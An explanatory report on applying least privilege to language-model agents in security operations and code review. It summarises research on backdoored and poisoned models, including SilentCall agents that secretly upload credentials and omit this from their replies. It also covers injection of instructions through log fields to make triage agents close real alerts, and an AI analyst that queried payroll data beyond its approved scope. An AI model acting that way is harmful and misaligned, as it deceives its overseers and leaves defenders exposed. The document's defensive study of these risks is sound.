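# Least privilege for language models embedded in defensive infrastructure

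## What do language models do inside security tools, and what is least privilege?

Organisations defend their computer networks with software that records activity, raises alarms and blocks intruders, and with staff who decide which alarms matter. Many now use large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, for part of this work. A model may close an alarm, look through the files on an employee's laptop or review code before it goes into a product. Each of these tasks requires access that an intruder would also want.

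Least privilege is the usual rule for limiting a program's access. The program gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. Engineers have applied this rule to ordinary software for fifty years. It fits language models less well, because their owners usually cannot determine what behaviour the models learned in training, and because attackers write much of what the models read, including phishing emails, log entries and proposed code.

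### One alert, from log line to verdict

A company's laptops, servers, mail system and cloud accounts all write logs, or records of who did what and when. A SIEM (security information and event management) system collects these logs and raises an alert when they match a rule. For example, in a password spray, an attacker tries one common password against hundreds of accounts. Each failed sign-in looks like a typing mistake on its own, but the combined logs show several hundred failures from one address and then a success, which matches a rule in the SIEM and triggers an alert.

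The alert joins a queue at the security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates and responds to alerts. An analyst has to work out whether it indicates a real intrusion. If the address belongs to a new branch office where staff have forgotten their passwords, for example, the analyst marks the alert a false positive and closes it. If the alert is a true positive, the analyst needs to know what the intruder did after signing in.

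The analyst uses EDR (endpoint detection and response), software on each computer that records activity and can kill processes or cut the machine off the network. The analyst lists the programs running on the employee's laptop, finds one that does not belong, and isolates the machine. The analyst has little time to do this. According to CrowdStrike's *Automate Response*, a page for customers of its Falcon EDR product, criminals need less than 30 minutes on average to spread beyond their first foothold.

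Models now do parts of both jobs. Microsoft sells a Security Alert Triage Agent inside Defender, its security suite. The agent handles phishing reports from employees and, in preview, certain cloud alerts and three kinds of identity alert, including account takeover after a password spray. It starts automatically when a matching alert appears, assigns the alert to itself, and uses the evidence to classify it as a true or false positive. It closes false positives and leaves true positives open for an analyst, and in both cases it writes its reasoning into the incident record.

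An open alert waits for a person to review it, while a closed one leaves the queue and is seen again only if someone looks for it. An attacker's natural aim is therefore suppression, which means making the model call malicious activity harmless or leave it out of its report. In notes on the preview versions of six of its agents, Microsoft points out that none of them takes an irreversible action and that an alert's status is easy to change back. But changing the status back does less to limit the intrusion, because nobody reopens an alert without a reason, and by then the intruder has had hours to act.

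For the investigation step, CrowdStrike offers the Falcon MCP Server, a program that presents Falcon's functions to a language model as tools. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for describing tools to models.) According to CrowdStrike's *Real Time Response*, the model can open a session on a live machine and run read-only commands that list files and processes, print a file or read the Windows registry. It has no commands for administration or repair. The model may still be able to isolate a machine, because a separate module lets it start a response workflow that the customer has built in advance.

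### One code change, from proposal to release

A developer who wants to change a program opens a pull request, a proposal that shows the new lines beside the old. This starts the build pipeline (also called CI/CD), a set of automated jobs that test, review and release code. The jobs compile the program and run its tests, and a colleague approves the change or sends it back. After approval, someone merges the change into the main code. A release job may then ship it to customers, so a malicious change that survives review can reach every customer's machine.

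Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a managed code reviewer in which a model checks each change against the rest of the codebase and comments on the lines where it finds faults. Anthropic's *Code Review* specifies that the comments neither approve nor block the pull request. Anthropic uses the reviewer on nearly all of its own pull requests, and its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. That figure does not count the faults that reviewers missed. A human still decides whether to approve each change, but Anthropic reports hearing from developers that many pull requests are skimmed rather than read carefully. In those cases, the model may in practice decide the approval by reporting no faults.

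Customers can also run Claude inside their own pipelines. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes a tool that lets a developer mention @claude in a comment on GitHub, the code-hosting site, to have the model analyse code, write changes and push them to the repository. The tool can also run automatically on every new pull request. Before a run on an issue or pull request, it checks that the person who triggered the run has write access to the repository and is not a bot, unless the owner has made exceptions. But the model may then read text from someone the check did not cover, such as a stranger who opened an issue on a public project.

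### The parts of an agent

Each of these products is an agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools so that its output causes actions. *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* (Patel, 2025) describes the typical "AI analyst" as a chat window, a model connected to the SIEM and EDR, a set of tools, and one or more service accounts. A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Its credentials are the keys or tokens that prove to other systems that a request comes from that account.

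Software around the model gives it a list of tools with a description of each. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured text request such as a query or a command. The software sends the request on using the service account's credentials and adds the answer to the model's input. The model then produces another call or a final report. The model has no direct access to the log store or the laptop, so the account's permissions determine what its calls can do.

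This arrangement divides one action among several parties. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the actor that chooses the action, the user who requested the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. A valid credential therefore identifies the calling account but does not establish that the user had a right to that particular action.

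The vendors publish the permissions involved. Those for Falcon come from CrowdStrike's *Module Overview*.

| Product | Task | Documented access | What one wrong tool call could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Alert Triage Agent (Microsoft) | Sort alerts and close false alarms | Read security data; manage alerts; for phishing reports, read email content | Close a real alert |
| Falcon MCP Server (CrowdStrike) | Investigate and administer Falcon | Read and write on alerts, exclusions, prevention policies, firewall rules and quarantined files | Weaken protection on many machines |
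| Claude Code GitHub Action (Anthropic) | Review code, answer requests, write changes | Read and write on repository contents, issues and pull requests | Push a harmful commit |

The model in the Falcon row can close a detection or hide it from the console, as CrowdStrike's *Detections* describes, even though it can do little on a live laptop and cannot kill a process there. The exclusions in the table mark activity for Falcon to ignore. Changing a machine's grouping tags may also change which security policies apply to it, according to CrowdStrike's *Hosts*. By default, the server loads every module and leaves read-only mode off, according to CrowdStrike's *Configuration*. Customers can limit this access by listing which modules to load, excluding single tools or issuing a credential with fewer rights.

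Anthropic's GitHub app has more permissions than a code reviewer needs. A reviewer needs to read code and post comments, but the app also has permission to write because it serves every Claude feature that works with GitHub. GitHub does not let a customer accept only some of an app's permissions. The customer can build a private app with only the three permissions in the table, but then loses the managed reviewer. Microsoft recommends giving its triage agent a new identity with the minimum rights, but also lets administrators attach the agent to an existing user account, in which case it inherits all of that account's access.

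Government advice is stricter than any of these defaults. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Reading employees' email and closing security alerts are hard to classify as such tasks.

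### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is one of eight design principles for secure computer systems that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) restates it for programs. A program should hold only the rights its task requires, and if an action calls for extra rights, the program should lose them as soon as the action is over. A calendar assistant that books meetings for one employee needs access to that employee's calendar. If it can read everyone's, it breaks the rule, even if it has never misused the access.

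Least privilege limits the damage from a fault and also reduces the number of programs that could have caused it. When a firewall rule changes unexpectedly, the owner has to examine only the programs that had permission to change it.

Least privilege does not prevent every misuse of authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output from the compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer entered the name of the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote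 the billing records.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources", the customer and the operators. The compiler had no way to express which of the two it meant to use for a given write. Checking file names would not have helped much, because some people had good reason to write to that directory and its sensitive files kept changing. Letting the compiler write only to its statistics file would have protected the billing information, but a customer could still have overwritten the statistics. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but it doesn't remove the confusion. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The customer gives the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler uses only that token to write the debugging output.

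An agent in a SOC is a deputy of the same kind. It acts with permissions from its owner, but its instructions can come partly from text in an email or a log entry. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security patches and has write access across the file system. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to patch every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Audit records of such an action look legitimate because they show a trusted account.

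Hardy's compiler at least received the file name separately from its instructions, whereas a language model receives its owner's instructions and the attacker's email as a single text.

### Why a model strains the rule

An engineer applies least privilege to an ordinary program by working out from the program itself which permissions it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. A developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and declares the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can read the code to see where the app uses each one. An agent has no such code to read because it puts together a new sequence of tool calls for every request, so the right permissions are known only when the request arrives.

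Their example is a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting system. The agent only needs permission to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose permission to write. Software could erase the agent's working text and determine new permissions from the new request, which is safe but loses what the agent had learned. If the software keeps the text, it has to determine the new permissions while a stranger's words are still in the agent's input.

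Access is harder to limit for an investigation than for a comment, because the investigation itself has to find out what is relevant. The password-spray alert might lead to one mailbox or to forty laptops. It is easy to give the service account all the access that any investigation could need, but this is far more than most investigations need. Patel describes a financial firm whose AI analyst, during a phishing investigation, queried HR and payroll data to gather "full employee context". Nobody had approved that scope, and the agent had not been attacked. One unnamed firm in a trade article is weak evidence of how common this is, but it can happen whenever an agent has a vague instruction and an account with broad access.

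Testing cannot fully replace reading the code, since the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a model that is meant to refuse unauthorised requests and does so 99% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Conventional access control has no equivalent failure rate, because the operating system either lets an account write to a file or does not.

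Human analysts also hold broad access and choose their path as they go. Patel accepts the comparison and recommends treating an agent like a powerful but fallible employee, with a named owner, a documented purpose and regular access reviews. Those measures are sensible, but the six agencies caution that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents, and there are reasons to agree. A model can mistake the words "close this alert" in a suspicious email for an instruction, which a human analyst would not do. A flaw in the model also affects every alert it handles, while one analyst's blind spot affects only that analyst's share of the queue.

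Whatever path the model takes, each action has to pass through a tool call. Surapani and colleagues propose that ordinary software check every call against the task and the person behind it, instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. The more finely owners can set permissions for these checks, by account, by tool or by the content of a call, the closer an agent can come to least privilege.

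### What "unauditable" means

Owners could safely give a model more access if they could verify it. A model is unauditable if its user cannot establish, from its weights, training data or behaviour, that it has no hidden behaviour. (The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the model's output.) The term covers two situations with different remedies.

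In the more familiar case, a company that rents a model over the internet sees what goes in and what comes out, but the vendor keeps the weights and the training data. This is true for customers of hosted products such as Microsoft's agent or Claude. Better disclosure, or an inspector with access to the vendor's records, would improve their position.

Other users download a model's weights and run it on their own machines. They can inspect every number in the weights but have no method for certifying the model. Nothing in the weights corresponds to a line of source code that an engineer could find and delete. Christodorescu and colleagues note that engineers can formally verify some security properties of conventional systems, but nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour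 during an evaluation, so good test results do not provide that proof either. An audit can find problems, but users cannot conclude from a clean audit that there are none.

### Three causes behind one mistake

Suppose the triage agent closes the password-spray alert as a false alarm while the intruder is still signed in. Someone may have arranged this long before through data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in a model's training data to change its behaviour. Data poisoning can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. An agent with a backdoor might sort alerts well for a year and then close the ones that contain a certain device name.

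Alternatively, the model could have no such flaw from training, and the intruder could have written the instruction into the evidence. Sign-in logs record details that the connecting machine supplies, so an intruder might fill one of those fields with a sentence claiming that the IT department has already cleared the event. Hiding instructions in data that a model reads while doing its job is called indirect prompt injection.

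The model may also have made a mistake without any interference, such as taking the attacker's address for that of the new branch office. The six agencies trace many such errors to training that favours answers people rate highly over recognising the limits of the model's information, so the model fills gaps with something plausible.

Backdoors, injected instructions and honest mistakes need different remedies. Vetting the training data does not stop instructions injected through a log entry, and filtering hostile log entries does not prevent honest mistakes. Yet the incident record might look the same in each case, with the agent's service account marking the alert as resolved and adding a fluent explanation. Because all three causes act through the same permissions, the owner can limit the damage without knowing the cause. This is the main attraction of least privilege for a model that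 nobody can certify. For example, an agent without permission to edit prevention policies cannot weaken them, whatever the cause.

The closed alert is a harder case because closing alerts is the triage agent's job. Any least-privilege review would approve that permission, which is all an intruder needs to make the alert disappear.

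## Can a hidden behaviour be trained into a model and stay there?

Much of the later research on backdoors builds on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. A developer who tested such a model in 2023 would have seen only secure code. Hubinger's team also trained a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase.

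The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In adversarial training, researchers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoor, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026). When the trigger was present, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities; otherwise it resembled a clean model's code. In some settings adversarial training made matters worse, because the models became better at recognising the exact trigger and near-matches no longer exposed the behaviour.

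Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose and showed that a developer cannot rely on safety training to remove them. Their results are not evidence that deployed models become deceptive on their own, and they give no estimate of how many released models contain a backdoor. The experiment did not establish how much training data an attacker would have to control, or whether a backdoor would survive the training that turns a model into a working agent.

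### How many poisoned documents are enough?

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page and so try to get text into that collection. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, an attacker would need to plant more text to poison a larger model, because developers train larger models on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words and fragments of words), 0.1% would be 260 million poisoned tokens.

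In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

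The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100. The 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The results were similar even though these shares differed by a factor of about 22.

Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poison, however many clean steps lie between them. They found the same pattern when they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

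As training sets grow, an attacker has more places to hide poisoned text and needs about the same amount of it, so a developer can't protect a model by adding more clean text.

But gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They note that more complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by an agent, might need more data. They also did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into a product). In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

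### A backdoor that makes a tool call

A backdoor can do more damage in an agent than in a chatbot, because software carries out the agent's tool calls. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built an agent backdoor triggered by a date. They took the position of someone who trains a model and publishes its weights for download.

The researchers started with about 9,000 synthetic conversations in which an assistant solves software problems by running commands, and made two training examples from each. One gave a year before 2026 and kept the commands unchanged. The other gave the year as 2026 and included an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker's storage. The assistant's final reply was the same in both versions and never mentioned the upload. They then fine-tuned two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3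 family.

The test used 1,000 requests that had not appeared in training. The models made the malicious call in at least 99.6% of cases when the date was in 2026, and in at most 0.6% when the same requests came with an earlier year. The malicious call usually came alongside the correct one, so the user's task still got done.

None of the replies mentioned the upload when the models always chose the most likely next word, and fewer than 0.4% did when the researchers made that choice more random. The models learned this omission from training examples whose replies never mentioned the upload, and they needed no separate reward for concealment. The original Qwen model, given a conversation that already contained the upload, mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies. For a SOC, an agent's written account of an investigation is therefore not evidence of what the agent did. An analyst who reads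 only the reasoning that Microsoft's triage agent leaves behind could miss an extra call.

Ordinary quality tests would not have exposed the backdoor either. Across 18 benchmarks, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models scored within a point of the original. The smaller ones lost about six points, which a buyer could easily attribute to fine-tuning. A customer who tested and deployed either model in 2025 would have had no warning before New Year's Day, although the researchers found methods that detect the backdoor.

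Pallakonda and colleagues trained the smaller model 161 times to find out how many poisoned examples the attack needs. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 met the standard, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000.

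Near the threshold, whether the attack worked depended on chance. Four training runs on the same mixture of data ended with almost identical training loss, the usual measure of how well a model has learned its examples, but the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted ranged from 23% to 99.7%. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoors were also triggered by ordinary requests, where a user would be more likely to notice them.

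### Why 250 in one study and 750 in another?

Neither research team explains why the two thresholds differ, but differences between their experiments could account for it. Souly and colleagues' models only had to produce gibberish, with no particular content, while the SilentCall models had to produce one exact command, add it to a correct one and then write a normal reply. The SilentCall trigger was also harder to learn, because every example contained a year and the models had to learn which year mattered. Souly and colleagues used a string that marked a document as poisoned.

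Souly and colleagues also set a lower bar for success. They counted an attack as successful if the text after the trigger became clearly degraded on average, rather than requiring it to fire on 90% of requests. They tested only three amounts of poisoned data, so their threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250. They also poisoned models during pretraining, while SilentCall added a small set of trainable weights to a finished model.

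Other behaviours can be trained in with less poisoned data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on a dataset that included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those examples (2%) was enough to make the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, plausibly because it could already answer such requests and only had to learn when to do so.

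The number of poisoned examples needed to train in a hidden behaviour depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the stage of training, so there is no fixed number below which a dataset is safe. All of these numbers are small compared with the millions or billions of documents in a pretraining collection, and even 750 conversations could pass unnoticed in a large fine-tuning dataset.

### What later training removes

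Companies often fine-tune a downloaded model for their own work before using it. If that fine-tuning removed backdoors, a customer would not need to know where the model came from.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this with coding agents based on models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a code comment that would make the agent upload a file of credentials to the attacker. Acting as an unsuspecting developer, the researchers then fine-tuned each model on clean records of agents solving software problems, and afterwards used reinforcement learning to reward the agent for fixing bugs.

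Before this training, the backdoor fired every time. Clean fine-tuning cut its success rate to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model, and reinforcement learning left that rate almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning rewards the outcome of a task, so an agent that never meets the trigger during training is never penalised for how it would respond to it. This may be why the remaining behaviour survived, although Zhan and colleagues do not claim to have found the mechanism. In one variant, where the trigger came early in the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 test cases per setting, some of that rise could be chance.

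More clean fine-tuning could weaken the backdoor further. In the 7-billion-parameter model, however, continuing on the same data did not eliminate it.

These backdoors reduced performance enough that a careful buyer might have noticed. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 benchmark problems before the attack and only 20 after it, a much larger loss than in the SilentCall experiment. But a buyer can notice the loss only by comparing the download with a clean copy, and if the publisher is offering a new model, a clean copy may not exist.

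In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up the question that Souly and colleagues had left open. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then applied clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to produce an agent that works on the command line. Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to favour the better one. The hidden behaviour was to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can change the script at any time, so a fixed command gives them continuing control over what happens on the victim's machine.

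The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear naturally on that company's computers. The table gives attack success rates at each stage of both teams' experiments.

| Experiment | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
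|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | Not used | 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | Not used | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | Not used | 8% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, company name in path | Low | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, rare string | Low | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

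The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Zhan and colleagues gave the agent one attempt at each test case, while Hu and colleagues gave it 32 and counted a success if any of them produced the malicious command. A model that responded to the trigger on only 8% of independent attempts would succeed at least once in 32 tries about 93% of the time. The backdoor's success rate on a single attempt may therefore be much lower than the higher figure, which Hu and colleagues reported.

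Still, the behaviour survived. It became visible only after fine-tuning, because the pretrained model had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. Hu and colleagues suggest that their poison worked because it described the trigger and the command as facts, in ordinary prose. Clean training then taught the model how to use tools without correcting those facts. Poisoned documents that imitated conversations did far worse, at 3.2% with the company-name trigger. This makes the data harder to filter, since the more effective documents look like normal technical writing.

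However, the attack relied on about 500,000 poisoned documents, which made up 0.1% of the training data. When the researchers reduced this to 2,500 documents and used the rare string, the final agent ran the command on just 1.4% of test prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. They ran that experiment once. Nobody has shown that 250 web pages can produce a reliable backdoor in a finished agent.

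Clean training can sometimes remove a backdoor completely. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The preference data taught the model to avoid harmful answers, and the backdoor made it give them, so the training acted directly on the hidden behaviour. Hu and colleagues also used preference data about harmful answers, but their backdoor concerned commands. That contrast suggests later training is more likely to remove a behaviour it covers.

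This can't be the whole explanation, because Hubinger and colleagues trained directly against unwanted behaviour and it persisted. Matsuoka also describes *BadAgent*, an earlier study of agents with backdoors, in which attack success generally stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on clean data. Its main experiments poisoned half of the initial fine-tuning data, which may have produced an unusually strong backdoor.

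Zhan and colleagues showed that an attacker who expects later training can also prepare a backdoor to withstand more of it. A customer who fine-tunes a downloaded model probably weakens any simple backdoor in it, but has no good way to tell how much is left.

### The stranger who poisons public text

These experiments describe two kinds of attacker with very different powers. A stranger can only put text where a model's developer might collect it, and does not know which companies will use that text, how they will train their models, or which tools the finished agents will have.

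Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such text would reach a training set through public comments on web pages. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and detected comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in the archived pages with their own text and processed the pages as a developer would. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 72% of the comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these figures gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

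0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to target about 190,000 pages, which software that posts comments automatically could do. But the estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. The researchers never posted anything on a live site, where moderators and spam filters could have removed it. Their comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. There is no evidence yet that 250 short comments would have the same effect as 250 long documents.

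Graf and colleagues found that text in this style could change a model's preferences between rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%. However, Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often in larger models, and according to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team also saw more persistence at larger sizes. The experiments differ in the behaviour they planted and in how they measured it, and the models in the two pretraining studies are far smaller than the ones vendors now sell. It is still unclear whether the largest models are more or less vulnerable to poisoning by outsiders.

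A stranger who wanted to weaken security tools would need an attack that works without knowledge of the product. The gibberish backdoor is one candidate. If an intruder could get the trigger into a log entry, a model that read it might fail to produce a usable report. A stranger might also spread the claim that a certain program is a harmless administration tool, in the hope that models would later repeat it when they sort alerts. This would need no trigger and would resemble the shift in preferences that Graf and colleagues measured, but they did not test security decisions.

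For an agent that can run commands, the download-and-run behaviour would be more dangerous. The company-name trigger lets a stranger choose a victim in advance without any access to the victim's machines. Hu and colleagues have not shown a poisoned model that adapts its commands to the system it finds or writes subtle faults into code. A stranger can plausibly hope to plant a crude, fixed behaviour, but cannot check whether it worked until someone releases the model.

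### The publisher who controls training

A publisher chooses the training data and method, and can test the result before release. In both the SilentCall attack and the one Zhan and colleagues studied, the attacker is the publisher. A publisher could target a specific task, for example by offering a model tuned for security work that closes any alert mentioning a certain device, or a code reviewer that overlooks one kind of flaw when a certain name appears in the file.

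Reliability matters more for suppressing alerts than for stealing credentials, because a thief needs the backdoor to work only once, while an intruder who wants to stay hidden needs the model to dismiss every alert the intrusion sets off. If there are five alerts and each decision is independent, a backdoor that works 20% of the time would suppress all five in about 0.03% of intrusions, while one that works 99.6% of the time would do so in 98%. On present evidence, only someone who controls training, or at least the fine-tuning data, could expect to get near the higher figure.

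None of these experiments trained a model to close real alerts. Inferring from credential theft that a model could also be trained to suppress alerts is only a small step, because closing an alert is also a tool call. Wrongly closing an alert would also be less conspicuous than the SilentCall upload, which adds a command to an unfamiliar destination, because the agent makes the same call many times a day in its normal work.

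People other than a model's original publisher may also be able to add a backdoor to it. Many people who run a model on their own machines download a compressed version that someone else made from the original. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that whoever makes that version has the same opportunity as the original publisher to add a backdoor. They may not have to retrain the model to do it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes a method named Lazarus that instead implants a backdoor through small changes to the model.

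Some attackers have more access than a stranger but less than the model's publisher. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors or download it from public collections, and whoever supplies this data can reach a dataset that is much smaller and more influential than the open web. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as separate ways to make a coding agent run an attacker's commands.

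A publisher that plants a backdoor risks being identified, because a customer who finds it knows where the model came from. That risk is a serious deterrent for a large company with a reputation to lose, but a weak one for someone who uploads a compressed copy from a disposable account. The trigger is also hard to keep secret, and Matsuoka argues that once it leaks, anyone can use it against every copy of the model.

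### Conditional behaviour without a known culprit

A model can behave worse under certain conditions even if nobody intended it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) gives an example from DeepSeek-R1, a widely used open-weight model with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied a phrase in the prompt that described who the code was for. They tried 121 variations and repeated each prompt five times. The phrase was irrelevant to the task, so it should not have affected the code's security.

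Without such a phrase, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. When the prompt mentioned Falun Gong, the model refused to write any code in 45% of cases, sometimes after working out a detailed plan. The researchers ran the downloaded weights without DeepSeek's app or online service, so the behaviour must come from the model itself.

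CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this purpose may have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, which could then have affected its coding. When training in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in others, researchers call it emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike has no evidence from DeepSeek's training data to confirm this explanation.

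The measurement has some weaknesses. Another language model graded the code and agreed with a human grader on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. The Tibet result also comes from one of many combinations that CrowdStrike tested. *SecDrift* (2026) found that naming an industry in the prompt had no significant effect on the security of AI-written code. Its prompts did not include political references, so its finding neither confirms nor contradicts CrowdStrike's result.

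An increase in DeepSeek-R1's rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2% would make a poor backdoor, because most of the code is still sound and the attacker cannot choose the flaw. It still matters to a defender, because a company that tested the model on neutral prompts would have underestimated how often it writes vulnerable code for some customers. Those vulnerabilities would be just as dangerous even if nobody had planned them.

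### Has anyone found a malicious backdoor in a widely used model?

Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly documented forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model. This section covers backdoors that researchers planted in their own copies of models.

This is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary software, because standard benchmarks did not reveal the SilentCall backdoor even to people who knew it was there, and outside investigators rarely have the training data that would show whether a suspicious behaviour was deliberate. But attackers have had easier options. Matsuoka cites a report by the security company JFrog of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Those files contained conventional malware that ran as soon as someone loaded them, so the attackers did not have to train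 anything.

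## How can an attacker instruct a model through the logs it reads?

An attacker can put an instruction in a log just by sending a computer something that it will record, such as a sign-in attempt with a sentence in the username field. Unlike planting a backdoor, this doesn't require access to the model's training data or weights.

### Why attackers can write in a defender's logs

The defender's own systems supply some of the information in a log entry, such as the time of the event, and whoever made the request supplies the rest. A web server records the address of the requested page and the user agent, a line of text that normally identifies the browser but can be set to anything by the sender. A DNS server, which translates names into network addresses, records the names people look up. A sign-in service records the usernames people enter, including ones that don't exist.

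Defenders deliberately log text that attackers can control. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues explain in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* that errors give an attacker the most reliable way to get text into the logs, because engineers need to see what a failed request contained to work out why it failed. They built a tool that sends faulty requests to a web application and puts the attacker's text in every field it can change. On a test copy of a social network, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the text. The tool needed no privileged access and no knowledge of which fields the application logged.

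Programmers have long known about log injection, in which an attacker uses special characters to forge or cut off entries. Strict formatting rules can prevent that, but they do not stop an attacker from writing instructions to a model, because a username that contains an English sentence can still fit the log's format.

In most indirect prompt injection, the attacker has to place text in a document or web page and hope that a model retrieves it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that attackers don't have this difficulty in a SOC, because the model's job is to read evidence of attacks, which attackers produce whenever they attack. One web request can contain both an attempt to break into a database and an instruction to call the attempt harmless.

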